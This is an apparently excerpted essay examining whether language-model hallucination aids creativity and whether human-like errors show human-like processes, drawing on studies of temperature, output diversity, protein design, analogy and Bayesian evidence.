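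Many critics of the theory argue that creative people are guided by what they know, and the psychologist Robert Sternberg once likened belief in the theory to a conventional religious faith. In the essay, O'Reilly is sympathetic to hallucination but makes a related point about art. Bach and Leonardo knew their traditions closely and changed one or two things at a time, rather than producing novelties at random.

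Whichever side is right about how people generate ideas, selection strongly affects what share of the ideas they keep are good. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a reviewer keeps every good idea and 5 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, the reviewer keeps one good idea and about 50 bad ones, so about 2 percent of the kept ideas are good. Doubling the number of good ideas raises this to about 4 percent. If the reviewer instead kept only 0.1 percent of the bad ideas, about half of the kept ideas would be good.

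Bown describes what can happen without a competent reviewer. A supermarket's app, which invented recipes from the items in a customer's basket, suggested an "aromatic water mix" that was original but would have produced chlorine gas.

### What temperature does to a story

People often call temperature a model's creativity setting. To test this, Peeperkorn and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, the single instruction "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people each rated five of 31 stories on five-point scales. They judged how novel and how typical each story was compared with the one produced by greedy decoding, how well its parts fitted together, and how easy it was to follow.

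Novelty rose by 0.31 points for each unit of temperature, so going from 0 to 2 added about 0.6 points. The stories also became harder to follow, by about half a point over the same range. Temperature had no reliable effect on the other two ratings. The researchers also used a computer to compare 100 stories at each temperature. Stories written at higher temperatures mostly fell within the same range as those written at lower ones, though a small batch was more likely to include an unusual story.

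This was a small experiment with one prompt and one model. Its raters were not experts, agreed only moderately, and did not rate creativity itself. Still, the result fits the word-association experiment, where a higher temperature produced more varied but less typical answers. Extra randomness adds some novelty and lowers quality somewhat, and the process of drawing tokens does not make valuable new ideas more likely than worthless ones.

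### Many answers, few ideas

Random draws from a language model are not a rich source of ideas, because its answers to the same open question tend to be similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 questions taken from real conversations with chatbots, repeating each question 50 times per model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between answers on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

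On a plot of the models' metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated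 questions suggests.

They also had a model label the comparison in each of 750 new metaphors about time, written by 15 models. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of them, and the weaver appeared in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. These percentages overlap because some answers offered several metaphors. So the metaphors did not fall into two groups, but the river did dominate. However, the metaphors for time were unusually uniform compared with those for the other 11 topics they tried.

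Neither paper shows that models are less varied than people. People have long used the river as a metaphor for time, and a crowd of people might choose it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected most of the answers came from language models.

Both sets of results show that random draws can change the wording of an answer many times without changing the idea. Changing the instruction had more effect on the ideas. When the prompt told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent of the classifiable answers to about 35 percent. The temperature setting was the same throughout, so added randomness can't explain the change. But the number of distinct ideas did not reliably rise, and nobody checked whether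 the new metaphors were any good.

### Novelty after fact-checking

If hallucination were the source of a model's creativity, reducing hallucination should make the model less creative. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected this in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* They applied three methods for reducing hallucination to older open models writing stories and solving programming problems.

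In *chain of verification*, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. This raised the novelty scores of most models, usually by 2 to 8 percent and at most by about 12 percent, for the smallest Llama on the programming problems. *Decoding by contrasting layers* compares token scores from an early stage of the model's calculation with the final ones, and favours tokens whose scores have grown. It lowered novelty slightly in most cases, and by about 8 percent at worst. Giving the model relevant documents to read, tested only on the programming problems, made no consistent difference.

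The novelty scores are narrow. A program's score is the share of its techniques that do not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem, and a program can score well without working. A story's score measures how rarely short runs of words repeat. A separate score for correct or coherent work within the rules hardly changed under any of the methods. The experiment didn't measure how many false statements each method removed, so the results can't be used to work out how much novelty is lost per error avoided.

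Chain of verification is a problem for the view that creativity depends on hallucination. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft stops the model from settling on its first idea. If so, checking can produce variation as well as filter it.

### False descriptions of molecules

*Can Hallucinations Help?* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that hallucinations can help. It tested seven language models on yes-or-no questions about molecules, such as whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating. Every prompt gave the molecule's structure as a line of letters and symbols. Some prompts also included a description written by a language model, and most of these descriptions contained errors. For comparison, the same questions were run with no description, a description from a program trained to describe molecules, or accurate facts from PubChem, a public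 chemical database.

The score is the percentage of times a model rates a random molecule with the property above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50. Scores are averaged over five sets of molecules. The last column uses GPT-4o's descriptions, which helped most overall.

| Model answering | No description | Accurate PubChem facts | GPT-4o's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.2 | 60.7 | 52.3 |
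| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.6 | 62.3 | 59.4 |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | 44.1 | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| ChemLLM 7B | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 56.1 | 55.3 |

Six of the seven models scored higher with GPT-4o's descriptions than with no description. But four of those six had started below 50, the score expected from guessing, and none of the improved scores reached 60. Five models had their best average with accurate facts, though it may have helped that these include the compound's name, which a model might recognise. Only Falcon3-Mamba did best with hallucinated text, and its score of 53.7 is not far above guessing.

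The comparisons also don't show why the descriptions helped. A flawed description still contains true statements, and extra text of any kind might change how readily a model answers yes. To isolate the effect of the errors, Yuan and colleagues could have corrected them and left the rest of the description unchanged, or replaced the description with irrelevant text of the same length, but they did neither. They collected 18,872 cases in which a false description made Falcon3-Mamba more confident of a right answer, and found that 85 percent of the descriptions misdescribed the molecule's structure. That figure would be informative only if such mistakes were less common in the descriptions that did not help.

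Randomness made little difference here. Yuan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 write the descriptions at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Its scores stayed within three points of one another and did not rise steadily with temperature.

### Hallucinated proteins

Defenders of hallucination often point to biology. The New York Times' *How Hallucinatory A.I. Helps Science Dream Up Big Breakthroughs* credits AI hallucinations with helping scientists design drugs and win a Nobel Prize. The 2024 prize in chemistry went partly to David Baker for computational protein design. His laboratory uses a method called hallucination, but the word has a different meaning there than it does for language models.

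Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), of Baker's group, describe the method in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. The researchers started with a random chain and had a neural network predict its shape, which was blurry at first. A program then repeatedly changed one amino acid at random and usually kept the change if the predicted shape became sharper. These steps are much like those of local sampling. After thousands of them, the network predicted a well-defined shape for a chain unlike any known protein.

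The researchers made 129 of these proteins in bacteria. Twenty-seven appeared to fold as expected, and detailed measurements of three closely matched the predictions.

A hallucinated protein is a proposal, and nobody claims that it exists in nature, so it is not false in the way an invented citation is. The method supports Campbell's theory, and here the variation is random. But two stages of selection, first by the network and then in the laboratory, turn the random changes into something useful.

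### A proof that a computer checked

Mathematics allows a stricter check than a laboratory does. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

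Language models, which sometimes make up facts such as birthdays, can therefore help to settle one of the most famous questions in mathematics, provided that no result is accepted until Lean has checked it. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, Lean rejects practically all of the bad ideas, so even a generator that is usually wrong can be useful.

The proof doesn't show that making mistakes helped. Lean rejects false steps, so the finished version contains none, and readers can't tell from it whether failed attempts pointed towards the right approach or only used up computing time. Finding out would require comparing two models that propose equally varied ideas, one of which makes fewer mistakes. Some of the selection was also human, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead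 near the end.

### Guesses that are marked as guesses

Defenders of hallucination can fairly reply that a model trained never to guess would also stop producing useful conjectures. Suppose a model suggests that an existing drug might treat some disease, and the suggestion has a 5 percent chance of being right. If a test costs £1,000 and a success would be worth £50,000, the test is a good bet, because its average return is £2,500. A model that answered only when it was at least 75 percent confident would never suggest the drug.

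But the model can make the suggestion without saying anything false. It can say "This drug might be worth testing, though it probably won't work," which is true and contains the whole conjecture. If it says "This drug treats the disease" instead, it will be wrong 19 times in 20, and a doctor who believes it has no reason to run the test. Popper's method depends on that test, so a conjecture is less useful to it when people mistake it for an established fact.

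Models can already mark their guesses in this way. A piece in Communications of the ACM describes asking ChatGPT for writing sceptical of geoengineering. ChatGPT's suggestions included works that it listed as still to be written, such as "The Hubris of the Stratosphere: A Feminist Critique of Solar Radiation Management". The title may be silly, but the label would keep anyone from looking for a book that doesn't exist. Bown observes that people can imagine freely without mistaking what they imagine for fact.

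Marking guesses might still lose something. The programmer who learned of the imaginary language feature had asked for an explanation, not ideas, and a more careful model would probably not have mentioned the feature. Some discoveries begin with accidents like this. How often a hallucination leads to one is unknown, and the published examples are the ones that turned out to be interesting.

Cowen can tolerate the accidents because a research assistant checks the facts in his books and blog readers check his posts. He acknowledges that this is a very special position. Someone without that help gets the same mix of conjectures and facts and has to work out which is which.

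## What similar errors show about the process behind them

People and language models make some of the same mistakes, especially when something familiar suggests the wrong answer. The argument's fifth premise is that such similar errors are evidence of similar processes. People often reason this way about one another. If two pupils both answer 325 when asked to add 257 and 168, their teacher will probably conclude that both forgot to carry a one into the hundreds column.

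The teacher's conclusion is reasonable because pupils have similar brains and learned the same method in the same classroom. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that experiments on people always rely on such background knowledge, and that researchers can't simply assume it holds for language models. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) connects hallucination to the philosophical problem of other minds, which is how we can know that other people have minds when we can observe only their behaviour. One traditional answer is that other people behave as I do, so they probably have minds too. This is an argument from analogy, as is the fifth premise.

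### Arguments from analogy

An argument from analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they share some further feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

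The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in two columns, one for each thing compared. The known similarities are the *positive analogy* and the known differences are the *negative analogy*, terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The *neutral analogy* consists of features known in one case but not yet known in the other, and the argument's conclusion is about one of these features.

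| Part of the analogy | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Familiar details mislead them on everyday questions | Familiar details mislead them too |
| Positive | They give plausible but false reasons for their answers | They do this too |
| Negative | Noise carries over from one answer to the next | Separate runs are independent |
| Negative | Nobody can switch the noise off | Greedy decoding removes the random draw |
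| Neutral | Some process in the mind produces the errors | A similar process may produce them |

Counting the rows would not show whether the analogy holds, because there is no fixed way to count properties and many are irrelevant. Hesse therefore required a causal link between the known similarities and the inferred one, whereas the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they agree in any other. Hesse also ruled out analogies between things that differ on an essential point. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, but a fluid is conserved as it flows and heat turned out not to be.

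Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher, found these rules too strict and proposed two conditions. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the further feature in the better-known case (*prior association*). Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the other case, with no critical difference that would break it (*potential for generalization*).

If people are the better-known case, the argument about hallucination fails because it lacks prior association, an established link in people between their errors and the process that causes them. Psychologists still disagree about whether noise in human thinking comes from mental sampling, the resources precision requires or something else, so there is no agreed process to carry over to models.

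The argument is stronger when it runs from language models to people. Studdiford and Lupyan switched off parts of a language model and found that it resembled people less, which ties a human-like pattern of errors to something inside the model. The inference from models to people is still uncertain. Training on human text could be the critical difference, because a model might learn from people's writing a habit that people acquired in some other way.

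A promising analogy can mislead scientists for years. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought atoms give off light at particular frequencies much as a tuning fork gives off a note, so they searched the frequencies for musical patterns. Quantum theory eventually explained the frequencies in a different way.

### Three adding machines

"Process" can mean several things. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that handles information. The *computational* level describes what the system works out and why, the *algorithmic* level describes the steps it follows, and the *implementation* level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

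Imagine three machines that take two whole numbers from 0 to 999 and return an answer for their sum. The first uses gears to add column by column, but a broken tooth stops it from carrying into the hundreds, so it makes the same mistake as the two pupils. The second is a chip running a program with the same steps and the same fault. The third is a chip that looks up stored answers instead of adding. Its maker got those answers by running the gear machine on all one million pairs of numbers.

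| Machine | 257 + 168 | 132 + 241 | Steps | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gears | 325 | 373 | Adds by column and drops a carry | Metal |
| Programmed chip | 325 | 373 | Adds by column and drops a carry | Silicon |
| Chip with stored answers | 325 | 373 | Looks up the gear machine's answer | Silicon |

The machines give the wrong answer to the first sum and the right answer to the second, which needs no carrying. They give the same answers as each other on every other sum, so they are the same at the computational level. The two chips are made of the same material and the gear machine of a different one, but only the programmed chip uses the same algorithm as the gear machine. Quite different mechanisms can therefore produce the same outputs from the same inputs, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*.

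The claim that hallucination and human noise come from similar processes makes most sense at the algorithmic level. At the level of implementation, brains and computer chips differ. Millière and Rathkopf warn that anyone who includes the physical material in the definition of an ability rules out machines without looking at any evidence. At the computational level, the claim means little more than that the outputs match.

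The chip with stored answers is the worrying case because language models also learned from a record of what people produced. They can answer questions that nobody has written down, so they are not lookup tables. But a model could still learn which mistakes people tend to make without learning what causes them.

### Affirming the consequent

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the whole way of reasoning from a match to a mechanism. They reconstruct it from published research that uses neural networks as models of the brain:

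1. If a network's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the network does what people do.
2. This network's output correlates with them.
3. Therefore this network does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin think that line 1 is false and that nobody really believes it. They point to how researchers respond when a network fails. For example, a change too small for people to see can make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, a mistake people wouldn't make. Anyone who firmly believed line 1 would have to conclude that the network's output had never really correlated with human behaviour. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs different training or an extra component.

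The reverse of line 1 is easier to defend: if a network does what people do, its output will correlate with theirs. But concluding from the correlation that the network does what people do is the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a street-cleaning lorry may have gone past. Guest and Martin also compare the reasoning to arguing that a digital clock must need winding because a clockwork clock does and both show the time.

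This is correct as a point about proof, but a wet street is still some evidence of rain. How strong that evidence is depends on how often streets get wet for other reasons. Guest and Martin accept that a careful "may" can turn the fallacy into a reasonable claim about probability. They also note that inference to the best explanation, which scientists use constantly, has the same logical form as the fallacy. They reply that it works only when there are good explanations to choose between, and that research on the brain may not have any yet. That is a fair worry about the choice of hypotheses, but it doesn't show that a match is worthless as evidence.

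### How far a match should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a model and people produce certain errors by a similar process, and let $E$ be the finding that their errors match:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the process is similar, and that a similar process would produce matching errors 90 percent of the time. Their belief after seeing a match should depend on how likely the match would be if the process were not similar.

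| Chance of a match without a similar process | Belief after a match | Belief after a failed match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the third row, for example, the belief after a match is 0.9 × 0.2 divided by (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.22. If training on human text would probably produce the match anyway, finding it barely raises the belief above 0.2. A failed match is more informative because it cuts the belief roughly in half.

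A drug discovery described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes close to the top row. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S. The shared sign was persuasive because morphine was the only other known cause. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might be a painkiller too, and tests proved him right.

Matches between people and models belong in different rows. If a model repeats a popular misconception, that misconception may well have appeared thousands of times in its training text, which puts the match near the bottom. Studdiford and Lupyan wrote their questions about stew and coffee themselves, so a model could not simply have copied the answers. But it could still have learned the association from text that constantly mentions stew on stoves, so a middle row seems right. A match in something that people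 rarely write down, such as how one person's answers to the same question change over a month, would be nearer the top.

Some scientists recommend a stricter rule. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, restates it in terms of degrees of belief: behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless some further feature, identified by a theory, justifies the inference. Under this rule, every match would go in the bottom row until someone found that feature. This would guard against reading too much into a chatbot's answers, but it would also discard the modest evidence in the middle rows.

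### Likenesses chosen after the fact

The calculation assumes that the researcher chose the comparison before knowing the result. Suppose people and models have nothing in common, and a researcher compares them on 20 features, each with a 30 percent chance of matching by coincidence. On average six will match, and the chance that none will is less than one in a thousand. A researcher who writes only about the matches will have an impressive list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to Mill's method of counting, noting that someone arguing for an analogy naturally stresses the similarities while a critic stresses the differences.

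Barros's comparison of articles about people and AI shows how this can happen without dishonesty. The search terms included "predictive processing" and "Bayesian perception", so articles that explain human hallucinations through prediction were more likely to turn up. Barros then sorted the findings into four types of hallucination, each with examples from people and from machines. One type, sensory hallucination, does not directly apply to a model that handles only text, and its machine example comes from DeepDream, a program that paints dog-like shapes over pictures. Barros also reports that some findings, such as people's emotionally driven hallucinations and models' errors in computer code, did not fit the categories neatly.

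A list of similarities drawn up after the fact can still be a good start if it leads to a test. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He then noted that nobody had checked whether pointed objects attract lightning as they attract the fluid, and called for an experiment.

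### Brains and models as predictors

The best case for a shared process starts from how brains and models work rather than from a list of their errors. Many neuroscientists think the brain constantly predicts sensory input and uses any mismatch to correct itself. Barros describes this using the probability rule above, with the brain weighing how well each hypothesis explains the input against how probable the hypothesis was to begin with.

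Suppose a walker hears a rustle in a wood at dusk, and a rustle is twice as likely if somebody is hiding there. A calm walker who thought there was a 10 percent chance that somebody was there should raise that to 18 percent. A frightened walker who started at 60 percent should go up to 75 percent, and may be quite sure they saw someone. (These numbers are also invented.) When the senses provide very little information, expectation can determine what a person perceives. Barros cites Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who are losing their sight see things that are not there.

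A language model that lacks a fact also falls back on what its training has made probable. In both people and models, false statements come from the mechanism that normally produces true ones, which is why they can be so plausible.

It is also very general, since weather forecasts and phone keyboards make predictions too. Guest and Martin make a related complaint about the claim that brains and neural networks both transform their inputs nonlinearly. The claim must be true, but it describes everything the brain does, so it doesn't explain anything in particular.

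The resemblance is weaker when we compare the steps of the two processes. The frightened walker can switch on a torch, look again and correct the mistake. When a language model draws a wrong token, nothing outside its own text corrects it unless the model has a tool such as a search engine. Barros acknowledges this difference.

Models learn from their prediction errors during training. The standard method, *backpropagation*, calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, working backwards through the network. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026), a study from Meta, compared these training signals with recordings of brain activity in people looking at photographs. The activity of trained networks lines up reliably with the successive stages of the brain's visual system, but the study reports that the training signals are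 misaligned with them. So even where networks and brains have similar representations, they may have learned them differently.

The predictive account also explains bias more naturally than noise. A walker who expects to see a figure will tend to see one every time. Barros gives noise only a small role, mainly in experiments on sensory deprivation, where the brain may amplify faint internal noise into apparent sights or sounds. The account needs a further theory, such as that the mind draws samples, to explain why someone gives different answers to the same question. So even if brains and models are both predictors in an interesting sense, this similarity would link hallucination mostly to people's stable errors.

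### Predicting the brain, and the reverse

Measurements of brain activity should be better evidence about process than errors are, and they provide some of the strongest support for the idea that language models and human thinking are related. Seminar slides from EPFL (2025), a Swiss technical university, describe neural networks as the best available predictors of brain function. They cite work by Tuckute and colleagues, who used language models to choose sentences that would control brain activity in the people who read them. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025) describes similar ambitions at Martin Schrimpf's laboratory, where Schrimpf hopes to build a "digital twin" of the brain.

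But a model can predict well for an uninteresting reason. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) examined a widely used benchmark that scores vision networks on how well they predict the activity of neurons involved in recognising objects. A good part of the score came from the backgrounds of the pictures rather than the objects.

Earlier research had found that models trained only on language could predict activity in the human visual system from captions of the pictures people were looking at. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) compared four people with six macaques, using the same 1,000 captioned photographs, and found markedly similar results in both species. Macaques have no language, so the models' success with people can't be good evidence that language shapes human vision, although some had interpreted it that way.

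In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2026), Muzellec and Kar asked whether the prediction also works in the opposite direction. Kar's group at York University in Toronto used recordings from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps to recognise objects. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the team used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, against natural backgrounds, and another 300 that showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or other variations.

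The features of the better vision networks explained about 50 percent of the variance in the neurons' responses. But when Muzellec and Kar tried to predict the networks' features from the neurons, they could not predict many of them. Suppose, for example, that the recorded neurons respond only to an object's shape, while a network has some units that respond to shape and others that respond to fine texture. The shape units are enough to predict every neuron, so the network scores perfectly on the usual test, even though no combination of the neurons could predict the texture units.

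Neurons from one monkey and neurons from another predicted each other about equally well, so the imbalance is probably not just a fault of the method. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), also by Muzellec and Kar, the features that could be predicted from brain activity were better than the other features at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. Those other features might still have counterparts elsewhere in the brain, since the recordings came from one region.

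These were vision networks, so the result is not direct evidence about hallucination. But comparisons of errors could have the same weakness, because a model might predict people's mistakes well and still contain a great deal that has no counterpart in people. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object*, another paper from Kar's group, report that the same brain region represents an object's perceived position, which current vision networks do not. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, argue that comparing patterns of alignment across several brain regions exposes further limits of such models.

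*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter standard: a model would pass only if its internal activity differed from a brain's by no more than brains differ between individuals. York's comparison between monkeys provides this kind of baseline, and the networks appear to fall short of it.

### When unlike errors mislead

Neither matching nor differing errors prove whether two systems share a process. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

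In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction between performance and competence. Psychologists who study infants have had to take it seriously. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, but their poor hand control hides this expectation.

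Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that could be only because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. So researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

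Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model must lack an ability if it fails a test of that ability. In one of their examples, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by checking which one it assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, because the first also requires them to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

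In another example, people outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When a later researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model may fail a test of whether it can keep track of someone's mistaken belief only because it can't answer in the required format.

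The wrong count of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, may be a case of this kind. It looks unlike any mistake an adult would make, but it probably comes from the way the model receives words rather than from an inability to count.

Such obstacles change the figures in the Bayesian example. In the row where a match has a 0.5 chance without a similar process, a failed match lowered the belief from 0.20 to 0.05. If an obstacle made even a model with a similar process fail to match people 40 percent of the time, the same failure would lower the belief only to 0.17.

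Researchers can also blame an obstacle for any failure, which is close to Guest and Martin's complaint about explaining away a network's failures. But researchers can test such an explanation by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the difference disappears, as they did with Nim. Millière and Rathkopf add that looking inside the model is the most direct check.

They also criticise *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means dismissing a model's ability because it works differently from a person's. A model that had learned a general method of addition would really be able to add, even if no human used that method. This is a good defence of models' abilities, but it doesn't support the claim that hallucination and human noise share a process, because a model that was fully competent by unfamiliar means would also make mistakes with unfamiliar causes.

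### Evidence that would count for more

The three adding machines look the same only to someone who can't try sums above 999 or touch the machinery. Fixing the carry takes one new tooth in the gear machine and one correction to the program in the programmed chip. The chip with stored answers would need 495,000 corrections, one for every pair of numbers that requires a carry into the hundreds. Interventions like these reveal the mechanism. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that prediction alone can't reveal it, and that researchers have to measure and manipulate a system's parts.

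Switching off parts of a model, as Studdiford and Lupyan did, changes only the model. A stronger experiment would find a change that affects people and models in parallel. The theory of mental sampling predicts that people's answers will vary more under time pressure, so researchers could test whether a model's answers also vary more, and in the same detailed pattern, when it has less room to reason.

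Researchers can also change how a network learns. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained vision networks that differed systematically in design, amount of training and type of images, to find out which of these makes a network resemble the brain. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) recommends disturbing and modifying models the way biologists do with fruit flies. One such method adjusts a language model so that its internal activity more closely matches recordings of people's brain activity.

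New predictions are also a better test than a good fit to old data. The chip with stored answers would have no entry for 2,570 + 1,680, while the other designs could be extended by a column. A review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte applies this idea to models of the brain. As Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) explains, neural networks are so flexible that very different ones can fit the same data, so researchers should choose test cases on which the models disagree. For hallucination, these would be questions where a model that had merely learned people's usual mistakes would answer differently from one whose mistakes had the same cause as people's. Studdiford and Lupyan took a step in this direction when they swapped a single irrelevant object and found that the match with people weakened.

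Matches on several error signatures would be more convincing than a match on one, provided they are independent. In the 0.5 row, one match raises the belief from 0.20 to 0.31, and three independent matches would raise it to 0.59. But if one feature of the training text explains all three, the second and third add almost nothing. It would therefore help to combine quite different signatures, such as which questions people get wrong, how one person's answers drift over time, and how distraction changes them.

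Finally, simple control models should fail to produce the match. The upside-down U in repeated probability judgements fails this test because many processes produce it. For hallucination, a useful control would be a program given only how often each wrong answer appears in the training text. If it matched people's errors as well as a language model does, the match would be evidence about the text rather than about the process behind either set of errors.
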